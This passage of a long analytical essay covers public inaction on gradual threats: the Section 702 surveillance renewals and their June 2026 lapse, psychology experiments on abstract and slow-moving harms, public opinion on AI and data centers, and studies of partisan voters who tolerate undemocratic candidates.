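The pattern fits a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because somebody may be watching. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so part of the drop may be a return to normal. The counts also include readers of English worldwide, and they do not show who stopped reading or why. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also found a decline in Google searches for sensitive terms after June 2013, though a much smaller one. Some chilling effect is plausible, but its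 size is uncertain.

Neither kind of change put much pressure on the government. Someone who stops reading about dirty bombs has reacted to surveillance without giving any official a reason to end it. People who avoid sensitive topics because they feel watched may also be slower to learn about the next threat.

### How attention faded

Interest in surveillance roughly followed Downs's cycle, with a newer alarm displacing the old one. In July 2013, 47 percent of Americans were more concerned that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, and 35 percent that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. In September 2014, after the Islamic State had seized much of northern Iraq and killed two American journalists on video, the figures were 35 percent and 50 percent.

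Votes in the House followed a similar course for several years. Agencies such as the FBI may search the communications collected under Section 702 for those of a particular American, and reformers want them to get a warrant first. The House has voted on this idea at least five times:

| Date | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 293 | 123 | Passed, but dropped from the final law |
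| June 2015 | 255 | 174 | Passed, but dropped from the final law |
| June 2016 | 198 | 222 | Failed |
| January 2018 | 183 | 233 | Failed |
| April 2024 | 212 | 212 | Failed on a tie |

The proposals differed in detail, and other events also affected the votes. The 2016 vote, for example, came four days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Even so, support fell at every vote from 2014 to 2018, which is consistent with fading attention.

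The 2024 tie doesn't fit this pattern, because no second wave of public interest preceded it. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) suggests that surveillance was probably last part of mainstream national discussion in 2013. Support in Congress recovered for other reasons. The surveillance court's declassified opinions had revealed that the FBI improperly searched for information about racial justice protesters and suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and many Republicans had come to distrust the FBI over its investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

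### What kept the issue alive

Expiry dates did the most to bring surveillance back before Congress. Amash had needed a majority to end the phone records program, and its defenders could save it by voting no. In 2015 the law was about to expire, so the defenders needed the votes to renew it, and opponents could win by blocking renewal. Congress has set a new expiry date each time it has renewed Section 702. Brookings calls the date a "forcing function" because it makes Congress examine a power that few voters are thinking about.

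The ACLU's lawsuit also continued regardless of how much the public cared. A district judge dismissed it in December 2013, but the ACLU appealed, and the appeals court ruled only weeks before section 215 expired. The lawsuit required lawyers who could stay on one case for two years, which is easier for an organization that already has staff and donors.

Technology companies gave many people protection they would not have arranged for themselves. Snowden's documents had revealed that the NSA was tapping the links between Google's data centers abroad, and American companies feared losing foreign customers. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way it said it could not undo. In 2016 WhatsApp finished giving a billion users end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can unlock, and almost none of those users had to do anything to get it.

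Encryption limits surveillance without ending it. A provider can't hand over messages it can't read, but it can still hand over account details and connection records, as the anoni.net community points out in its article *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The provider may also hold readable backups.

### Renewals of Section 702

Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018. In December 2023 it added a short extension to the annual defense bill, and in April 2024 it renewed the law for two more years. The 2024 law prohibited the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of crime, with some exceptions. It also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help, a change Brookings describes as very controversial.

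Supporters of the law argue that the FBI needs no warrant to search the messages because the government has already obtained them lawfully. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares the searches to looking up a suspect's tax returns, which the government also already holds. The surveillance court accepts the supporters' argument. Critics reply that no judge ever approved collecting the messages of the particular American the FBI is searching for, so the search is the first point at which a judge could protect that person. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that such a search may need its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, and a district judge supported that view in the same case in December 2024.

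Even without a warrant requirement, the FBI's searches for information about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general both credited the 2024 law with at least some of the improvement in the FBI's compliance. This partial correction came more than ten years after PRISM was exposed. The collection itself did not shrink, and the government had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025.

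### The lapse of June 2026

The law was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes. In 2024, while out of office, he had written "KILL FISA", referring to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which contains Section 702 (Reason, *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'*, 2026). Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had voted for the warrant amendment in 2024 but now supported an unchanged renewal.

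Shortly after midnight on 17 April, more than a dozen House Republicans blocked a five-year FISA extension. About 20 Republicans then joined most Democrats to defeat an 18-month version, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). Congress passed a ten-day extension instead.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with some new limits but no warrant rule. Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate. Congress therefore passed another stopgap, this time for 45 days. The House approved it 261 to 111, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), a report by National Public Radio (NPR).

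By early June, congressional negotiators were moving toward a three-year extension of Section 702 with moderate reforms. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, the official who oversees the intelligence agencies. Pulte was a housing regulator with no known national security experience, and had used that position to pursue mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump considered enemies. Democrats said they would not renew Section 702 while Pulte was Trump's choice.

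The House then rejected another temporary extension, 198 to 218. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, 19 Republicans and nearly all Democrats voted against it. Trump named a more widely respected candidate, Jay Clayton, on 11 June, but that didn't break the deadlock, and Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June.

The quarrel over Pulte best explains why the law lapsed on that date. The House had passed a similar stopgap by a wide margin six weeks earlier, and Pulte's selection was the main new development since then. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that "lots of pain might have been avoided" if Trump had chosen Clayton a week sooner. Himes and most of his party had supported the law before. In 2024, 147 House Democrats, or 71 percent, voted to renew it, according to House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes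 One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026).

Pulte can't be the reason there was a June deadline at all. If the Republicans who wanted a warrant rule had given way in April, the law would have run until late 2027 or longer. Their votes mattered in June too, when the extension would have had a majority of 217 to 199 if all 19 had switched sides. Most Democrats had already voted against the 18-month extension in April, so not all of their opposition was new. Grayer (2026), in *FISA*, reports that some Democrats who used to support the law did not trust the Trump administration with it.

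Broad public pressure probably had little direct effect on any of this. No protest or surge in public concern comparable to that of June 2013 preceded the votes. The pressure came mainly from distrust between the parties and from members of Congress and advocacy groups who had wanted a warrant rule for years. But their campaign would have achieved much less without the expiry date, which meant that a dispute over one appointment was enough to make the law lapse.

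The lapse did not stop the surveillance. The surveillance court approves the program for a year at a time, and each approval stays in force even if the law expires first. The court had last approved it in March 2026, so collection could continue until 17 March 2027. Companies that refused to cooperate risked fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), another NPR report. In November Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

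### Attempts to restore the law

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it before the new members took office in January. Himes, who was in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, was unusually frank about why. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that he expected "a very different 702" if the next Congress wrote it.

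Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill. Members who wanted a warrant rule would then have to accept the renewal without one or vote against the whole bill. On 12 November the advocacy group Demand Progress and 26 other organizations asked congressional leaders not to attach the renewal. The signatories listed in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) include the ACLU, which had sued over the phone records in 2013.

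Privacy groups have more influence than they did in April, but voters probably did not mean to give it to them. Privacy advocates say in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that renewing the surveillance powers early would go against the will of the voters. That assumes people voted with surveillance in mind. Elections decide many issues at once, so a party can win for other reasons and still change surveillance law.

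Democratic leaders were divided. Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, thought renewal that year was unrealistic. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter article from 23 November, adds that the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed using the defense bill.

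As of early December 2026, Congress had not restored the law. The final text of the defense bill was still unpublished on 4 December, though Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that it could appear within days. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) describes lawmakers' fears that the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over the war with Iran and military spending. Negotiators were considering adding it to a bill to fund the government after 11 December.

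Supporters of a quick renewal warn that if Congress waits until 2027, officials may not have time to get new court orders before the old ones run out in March. But Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that wants a warrant rule, argues that once the government applies for new orders, the existing ones stay in force until the court decides. If she is right, the next Congress could take time to debate a warrant rule without interrupting the program, but the March deadline would also put less pressure on the government to accept one.

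## Experiments on abstract and gradual threats

Few Americans took part in the fight over Section 702 in 2026, although many had told pollsters that they disliked mass surveillance. One popular explanation is that the threat is too abstract, because most people never see the database and any harm will probably fall on someone else, years from now. Another is that such threats grow too slowly for people to notice. Psychologists have tested both ideas, but mostly in experiments on climate change, charity or everyday activities, so the results may not apply to surveillance or AI.

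### Construal level theory

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, the best-known theory of why distant things feel abstract. It proposes that people picture distant things in general terms and near things in concrete detail. When a friend's wedding is a year away, people think of love and well-dressed guests, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. Distance can be in time, space, likelihood or social relation (how unlike oneself another person is).

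The theory doesn't clearly imply that people will do more about a threat once it feels close, though many campaigners and researchers have drawn that conclusion. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that closeness should change how people decide but not, in itself, make them more willing to act. In its two experiments, people who focused on climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when judging risks and policies, while those who focused on it as near relied more on fear.

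Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support the theory, but most were small. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested its central claim with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants read a list of activities and chose between two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices were the concrete "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract "securing the house". According to the theory, people should choose more abstract descriptions when they imagine the activity as distant.

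The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that the distant version led to more abstract choices.

| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A home near one's own city | A home near a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social relation | A person similar to oneself | A person unlike oneself | No matching study | −0.27 |
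| Likelihood | A friend has a 95 percent chance of moving | A 5 percent chance | No matching study | 0.03 |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. The original study had 32 participants, but a study would need almost 5,000 to reliably detect an effect as small as the new one.

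The social result was the opposite of the prediction because of a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering, and people chose flattering descriptions for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared.

Defenders of the theory replied in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the survey's language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. They also ran a new study that found an effect of temporal distance. The complaint about attention has some basis, since 17 percent of participants failed a question about what they had just been asked to imagine. But excluding them hardly changed the estimates, and the effects did not differ noticeably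 between languages.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, describes a separate project that repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with samples two and a half times the original size. Nineteen failed to replicate. This result is harder to dismiss because the project did not depend on one questionnaire.

Time may still have a small effect on how abstractly people think. People can also think more abstractly when researchers directly tell them to, which suggests that the difference between abstract and concrete thinking is real. But distance alone seems to do little to shift people between the two. None of the four multi-laboratory experiments measured action, so abstract threats could still motivate people less for some other reason.

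### Whether the threat feels distant

People may not see the threat as distant. For *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) analysed 27 opinion polls from around the world on climate change, the standard example of a distant danger. They found that most people thought it was happening now and nearby. The psychologist Ben Newell, in a UNSW article about the review, *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), writes that almost half of Americans in a 1997 poll already believed climate change had begun.

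People who saw climate change as more distant did not consistently do less about it. In some studies, those who thought it affected faraway places were more willing to support action. The reviewers also examined 30 studies that tried to change how distant the problem felt, and found little evidence that this increased action. For example, people who watched a video about local damage did not differ in their intentions from people who watched one about damage elsewhere.

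Newell suggests instead strengthening people's belief that they can act and that their action will have an effect. This advice fits the collective action problem. The resident who kept her $50 in the earlier example did not need another leaflet about the police programme, but she might have donated if she had learned that a lawyer had taken the case and needed only a few more donors.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

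People can fail to notice a threat that feels near if it grows slowly and they keep adjusting their idea of what is normal, which researchers call a shifting baseline. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) estimates how fast people make this adjustment for temperature.

The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets with a known location in the continental United States, posted between March 2014 and November 2016. For every county and week, they counted the tweets that mentioned weather and compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. Some places had warmed a good deal since then and others had not, so they could test whether people commented less on an unusual temperature after recently living through several like it.

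In simplified notation, their model was

R = f₀(A₀) + f₁(A₁) + f₂(A₂) + … + controls

R is the logarithm of the number of weather tweets. A₀ is how far this week's temperature departs from the old average, A₁ is the departure in the same week last year, and so on back through 15 years. Each f is a curve the researchers fitted to the data. The controls include rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users. If the same departure a has occurred every year for n years, its remaining effect on R is f₀(a) + f₁(a) + … + fₙ(a).

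In cold weather, an unusually cold week led to more tweets about the weather. Similarly cold weeks two to eight years earlier reduced the number of tweets, and after about five consecutive years of such cold, the two effects canceled out and people no longer tweeted about it more than usual. The response to humid heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

People might comment less on extreme temperatures because they have adapted, for example by buying warmer coats. To check, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped talking about the conditions without adapting to them.

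People with short memories of the weather can miss a very large change. Suppose a town warms by half a degree Celsius every decade. After 60 years it is three degrees warmer, but if people compare each year with the weather about four years earlier, it always seems only 0.2 degrees warmer than normal. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under a high-emissions scenario. On average, 26 percent of years in this century would seem cooler than expected.

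The tweets cover less than three years, so the estimate comes from comparing places with different histories, not following the same people as they got used to a change. Twitter users who share their location are also an unusual group. Nobody has shown that people adjust to police powers as fast as they do to weather. If they do, a government that extended its powers a little every few years might never cause much alarm.

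But political baselines have some protection against being forgotten that temperatures lack. Constitutions and old statutes record the earlier rules, and civil liberties groups employ people to keep track of them. A lawyer can still look up an old requirement that police get a warrant, even if the public forgets it within five years.

### Gradual change that looks sudden

The way people learn about a slow change also affects how serious it seems. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, compared continuous data, such as temperatures, with binary data, which can take only two values. Nature Human Behaviour published the final version in July 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

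In the first experiment, 799 Americans read about Townsville, an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both. People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, against 6.6 for people who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

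A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. Among those who saw the lake data, 73 percent thought the pattern had clearly changed at some point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. People who perceived such a change also rated the impact higher. The researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change, so there was no actual shift in either set.

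Even an ideal statistical reasoner is prone to this illusion. Liu and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that a series X of N observations changed after year i:

P(i | X) ∝ P(i) × P(x₁, …, xᵢ | θ₁) × P(xᵢ₊₁, …, x_N | θ₂)

P(i) is the probability of a change in that year before seeing any data, which the researchers set equal for all years. For the lake, θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances of freezing before and after the change, and for temperatures they are the average temperatures. Winters naturally vary by several degrees, so the model can treat a slow rise in temperature as ordinary variation. Ordinary variation is a less likely explanation when a lake that used to freeze now mostly doesn't, so the model often identifies a particular year as the point of change.

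The difference also appeared with records from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.76 and 6.71. Emotion may explain part of it, because losing a skating season is sadder than a rise in temperature. When the researchers relabeled the same binary data as above or below 29 degrees Fahrenheit, the label mattered when the trend was unclear but not when it was strong.

Participants rated a graph they saw once, in a study that took about two minutes. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became more willing to act, and they acknowledge that this needs further work. People who saw the lake data did agree more closely on when the change had happened, which is relevant to protest because a crowd needs a shared occasion to gather. A yes-or-no event, such as a court losing its power to review arrests, provides that occasion, unlike a gradual rise in the share of arrests that software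 recommends.

### Identifiable victims

Campaigners often try to make an abstract harm concrete by telling one person's story. The classic evidence for this approach comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters described hunger in Africa with statistics, and others showed a photograph of a little girl with a short description. People who got the statistics gave an average of $1.17, and those who got the girl's photograph and description gave $2.83.

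The researchers also taught half of the participants that people usually react more strongly to individuals than to numbers. The lesson reduced donations for the girl to $1.36 and left donations in response to the statistics almost unchanged, at $1.26.

Later work has not supported the basic effect. The entry *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found practically no effect. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from this field and found a correlation of only 0.05. When Maier and colleagues corrected those results for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002. A replication of a similar experiment about sick children, with 1,835 Americans, also found no effect, though its donations were hypothetical.

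So a sympathetic victim probably won't shorten the recognition delay by much. Named victims are still useful because courts require an identifiable victim, as the failed lawsuits over warrantless wiretapping showed.

### Digital resignation

People who understand and dislike a threat may still do nothing because they think resistance is useless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), media and privacy researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to.

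The idea grew out of a 2015 survey of 1,506 American adults by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper. Eighty-four percent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65 percent agreed that they had come to accept having little control. The researchers classed the 58 percent who agreed with both statements as resigned. People who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to give up their data for a discount, which weakens the case that public education will produce resistance.

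Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage resignation about privacy. The name "privacy policy," for example, leads many people to assume that a company won't share their data, when the text may say that it will. Companies also use legal jargon, hide the relevant link, or calm customers with settings that change little. Giving up is then reasonable, because spending an evening on these settings gains a person very little privacy.

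Resigned and indifferent people look the same from the outside. Both click "accept", and both would have made only the modest changes in behavior that followed Snowden's disclosures. The survey can't fully separate them, because an indifferent person can easily tell an interviewer that they want more control. A better test is to make resistance easy or give it a real chance of success. Indifferent people will still do nothing, but resigned people may act, as some did in the early 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, when taking part could be as simple as deleting an app. Resignation may therefore make it hard to tell how many people would join a protest that looked likely to win.

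### Worry about AI

A similar gap exists between what people say about AI and what they do. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March 2026, 57 percent said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite.

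Few people name AI as their country's most important problem. When Gallup asked Americans that question in 2025, advances in computers and technology typically accounted for 1 percent of answers or less.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Pew and NBC asked directly about AI, whereas Gallup's question, as Peters and Hogwood warned, can miss lesser issues that people do care about. If every American considered AI the fourth most important problem, it would hardly appear in Gallup's results. People worried about AI may also name a related problem instead, such as jobs or the cost of electricity. Still, concern about AI is widespread but its salience was low, at least in 2025, so a politician who reads these polls has little reason to expect a vote on AI to decide an election.

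### Opposition to data centers

Many Americans have nonetheless organized against the data centers that house AI. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 local groups in 24 states that opposed them. It estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, about seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area.

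This opposition can work quickly, as it did in Tucson, Arizona. On 17 June 2025 the county's board of supervisors approved the sale and rezoning of land for a large data center called Project Blue. Residents of the desert city filled public meetings to object to the project's demand for water and electricity. The developer wanted the city to annex the site so that it could use city water, but on 6 August, seven weeks after the county's vote, the city council voted unanimously against annexation. The correction was only partial, because the developer went on to pursue a version of the project without the city.

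The movement against the power that AI may give to a few people is tiny by comparison. A protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew a few dozen people, and a march through London's technology district in February 2026 drew a few hundred. These protesters were mostly worried about AI safety in general, and concentrated power was only one of their concerns.

Data centers may provoke more opposition than AI-enabled power grabs because they are more concrete and because they give opponents a decision to contest. A data center is a large building that may hum all night and raise the neighbors' electricity bills, whereas most people have never seen an AI-enabled power grab, in which a small group uses AI systems in place of human supporters. The data center's developer also usually needs a permit or a rezoning. A local council votes on it on a known date, and a few hundred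 angry residents can be a large share of the people who elect that council. Opponents can win by getting officials to say no, much as opponents of surveillance could win by letting a law expire, but an AI company doesn't need a council's approval to gain influence over a government.

The costs of a data center also fall mostly on its neighbors, the kind of small group that Olson expected to organize readily.

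Other campaigns suggest that the chance to influence a decision matters a lot. Facial recognition is about as abstract a threat as a phone database, but several American cities have banned their police from using it after campaigns aimed at city councils. In Georgia, rising electricity bills were a concrete harm, but they affected people across the state, including those far from any building site. Voters could respond because they elect the commission that regulates electricity prices. In November 2025, two Democrats who had campaigned on power bills and data centers defeated Republican incumbents on the commission, each with more than 60 percent of the vote.

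People can also protest concentrated power in large numbers when they associate it with a particular leader. Millions of Americans joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump in October 2025, even though there was no local permit to contest. Their complaint was partly about the limits of presidential power, an abstract issue, but it had a familiar target and the support of one side in a bitter partisan conflict. If a company or agency gains power quietly through AI, its opponents may have neither a familiar target nor partisan support.

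None of these comparisons cleanly separates the effect of a concrete harm from the effect of having a decision that people can influence, because most successful campaigns had some of both. Zoning rules offer a better test because some places let developers build data centers without a public vote. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else, did so in many areas until March 2025. If residents organize much less where no vote is required, even though the noise and the bills are the same, then having no decision to contest probably explains much of the public's inaction on AI and concentrated power.

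## Experiments on voters who excuse their own party

An election lets citizens influence a decision on a known date, and voting takes much less effort than suing a government or organizing a march. Voting should therefore be one of the easiest ways to remove a politician who threatens people's freedoms. But to do so, a voter may have to support a party whose policies she dislikes. More than 80 percent of Americans call democracy fairly or very good, according to Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy*, but that figure is little help in estimating how many would vote for such a party to protect their freedoms.

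In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik tried to measure how readily voters excuse their own party. They used a candidate-choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between invented candidates whose party, policies and conduct the researchers assign at random.

### A model of the voter's choice

The two political scientists started from a model in which every voter dislikes undemocratic behavior but also cares about policy. With only one policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

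u = −α(x − p)² − δM

Here x is the voter's favorite policy, p is the candidate's platform, and α is how much the voter cares about the issue. M is 1 if the candidate takes an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, and δ is the weight the voter puts on democracy.

Suppose candidate 1 stands to the right of candidate 2 and is the only one to take an undemocratic position. A voter still prefers candidate 1 if

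x ≥ (p₁ + p₂)/2 + δ/(2α(p₁ − p₂))

Graham and Svolik illustrate the model with α = 8, δ = 2 and platforms at 0.2 and −0.2. If both candidates respect democracy, everyone to the right of 0 votes for candidate 1. If candidate 1 adopts an undemocratic position, the dividing line moves to 0.31, and candidate 1 loses the voters between 0 and 0.31. With platforms at 0.4 and −0.4, the line moves only to 0.16, because the candidates differ more on policy and fewer voters will sacrifice the policy they prefer. Candidate 1 also loses fewer voters if most hold extreme views, since few are near the middle.

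### The experiment

In August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans each made 16 choices between two candidates for a state legislature. They saw each candidate's party and personal background, one economic policy, one social policy, and one other action or statement. In seven of the choices, one candidate's action or statement was undemocratic and the other's was harmless, such as having served on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In four others, both were harmless, which provided a baseline.

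The undemocratic positions were limited steps that politicians of either party might take, described without loaded terms such as "gerrymandering". The same people had rated these practices one to three weeks earlier, and the vast majority had recognized them as undemocratic.

On average, an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50.0 to 38.3 percent, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. The size of the loss depended on the position:

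| What the candidate supported | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Prosecuting journalists who accuse the governor of misconduct without revealing their sources | 16.1 |
| Ignoring unfavorable rulings by judges the other party appointed | 14.1 |
| Redrawing districts to give the candidate's party two extra seats | 10.6 |
| Rule by executive order if the other party's legislators don't cooperate | 10.5 |
| Banning certain political rallies in the state capital | 10.2 |

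Voters punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or a conviction for underpaying taxes.

Respondents also punished their own party's candidates much less. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican who both had harmless records, 63.1 percent chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 percent still did, so the candidate lost only about 13 percent of the party's supporters. When the other party's candidate took such a position, that candidate lost 34 percent of the respondents who would otherwise have crossed over. Independents who leaned toward a party abandoned its undemocratic candidates in large enough numbers for those candidates to lose, but most strong partisans stayed loyal.

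Primaries let voters reject an undemocratic candidate without helping the other party. Such candidates did lose slightly more in contests within one party (13.3 points) than in contests across parties (10.4 points). But supporters of the other party punished them most, and most states don't let those voters take part in the primary.

Random assignment also produced many candidates who seldom appear on a real ballot, such as Republicans to the left of their Democratic opponents. Graham and Svolik therefore removed the least realistic contests step by step. The loss was 10.4 points when a Democrat faced a Republican, 7.3 when their platforms also differed, and 3.5 when the Republican was also to the right of the Democrat on both issues. The most pessimistic conclusion in *Democracy in America?*, that only 3.5 percent of voters realistically punish violations, rests on this last figure. The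 estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to 9.5, so the real loss could be zero or nearly three times as large.

### Where the lost votes would matter

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and a candidate expected to win by 55,000 to 45,000 proposes to ignore the courts. If 3,500 of her voters switch to her opponent, she still wins by 51,500 to 48,500. If she had been expected to win by 53,000 to 47,000, the same switch would make her lose by 50,500 to 49,500. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, so a loss of 3.5 percentage points can reverse only a lead of less than 7 points. The table shows the candidate's vote share after each of the two estimated losses.

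| Share before | After losing 3.5 points | After losing 11.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48.5%, loses | 40.3%, loses |
| 55% | 51.5%, wins | 43.3%, loses |
| 60% | 56.5%, wins | 48.3%, loses |
| 65% | 61.5%, wins | 53.3%, wins |

In 2016, only 5.1 percent of US House districts (about 22 of 435) had a margin below 6.9 points, the exact threshold in Graham and Svolik's calculation. In 2018, 15.2 percent did (about 66). These numbers would be smaller if disappointed voters stayed home instead of voting for the opponent, because each of them would reduce the candidate's margin by one vote instead of two.

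Graham and Svolik conclude that in most districts a candidate of the dominant party could openly violate a democratic principle and still win. That is true of individual politicians, but a party needs to win a majority of seats. Republicans won the House in 2024 by 220 seats to 215, so they would have lost control with three more defeats. The risk of losing a few votes can therefore deter party leaders even if it barely worries a legislator in a safe seat.

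### An assault on the eve of an election

A May 2017 special election for Montana's only House seat provided a test with a real candidate. The evening before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a Guardian reporter who had repeatedly asked him about health care. Montana's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. But election officials had already received more than 92 percent of the absentee ballots, so most absentee voters had chosen without knowing about the assault.

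Graham and Svolik calculated how much the Republican vote share in 87 precincts had changed since the November 2016 House election, separately for absentee and election-day voters. The absentee change shows roughly what would have happened without the assault. The Republican share fell 3.6 points more among election-day voters than among absentee voters, which is the estimated effect of the news. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if the two groups have different politics, as long as their votes would have shifted by the same amount without the news.

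The loss depended on partisanship here too. The estimates imply a loss of about 8 points in a precinct that split evenly in 2016, 2 points in one where Republicans won 70 percent, and none in one where they won about 76 percent.

Gianforte won by 50.2 to 44.1 percent. About 73 percent of the ballots were absentee, and if absentee voters had reacted as election-day voters did, his share of the two-party vote would have fallen from 53.2 to roughly 50.6 percent. He would probably still have won, but barely. He later pleaded guilty to misdemeanor assault, won re-election in 2018, and became governor of Montana in 2021.

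The study covered only five counties, and other late campaign news could have influenced election-day voters. Voters may also judge a personal crime, such as hitting a reporter, differently from a plan to prosecute journalists. The case does show that early voting makes timing more important, because even exposure within hours can come too late for most of the electorate.

### Why partisans tolerate violations

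In Graham and Svolik's model, voters recognize a violation and decide that something else matters more. Suthan Krishnarajan, a Danish political scientist, argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) that many people avoid this choice by changing their idea of what is democratic. In experiments in the United States and 22 democracies, people considered undemocratic conduct more democratic when it promoted policies they wanted. They also tended to call a politician undemocratic for pursuing policies they disliked, even when the politician had followed the rules.

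Graham and Svolik's respondents recognized the violations, but they rated them before learning which candidates would adopt them, and could have changed their minds once a candidate they liked was involved. If Krishnarajan is right, the recognition delay may never end for many of a governing party's supporters, however much publicity a violation gets. His theory would also help explain why Republicans and Democrats switched positions on NSA surveillance after the presidency passed to the other party.

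Some principles seem harder to reinterpret than others. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, ran its own candidate-choice experiments. In *Who Will Defend Democracy?* (2020), John Carey and other members of the group found that both ordinary citizens and major campaign donors punished violations regardless of party. The exception was support for voter identification laws, which divided respondents by party, especially the donors. In the group's earlier work, according to a University of Rochester article, participants from both parties valued independent courts and neutral investigations but strongly disagreed about voting rights and equal access. A threat to the courts may therefore alarm both parties sooner than a change in voting rules that one of them sees as protection against fraud.

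Fear of the other party is another reason voters excuse their own. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023), Alia Braley and colleagues found that American partisans were more willing to break democratic norms if they believed their opponents would. In two experiments with about 4,400 people in total, the researchers told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democracy than the partisans had thought. This made participants more committed to democracy themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who break its norms. An aspiring autocrat can exploit the same fear by accusing the opposition of planning to rig the next election.

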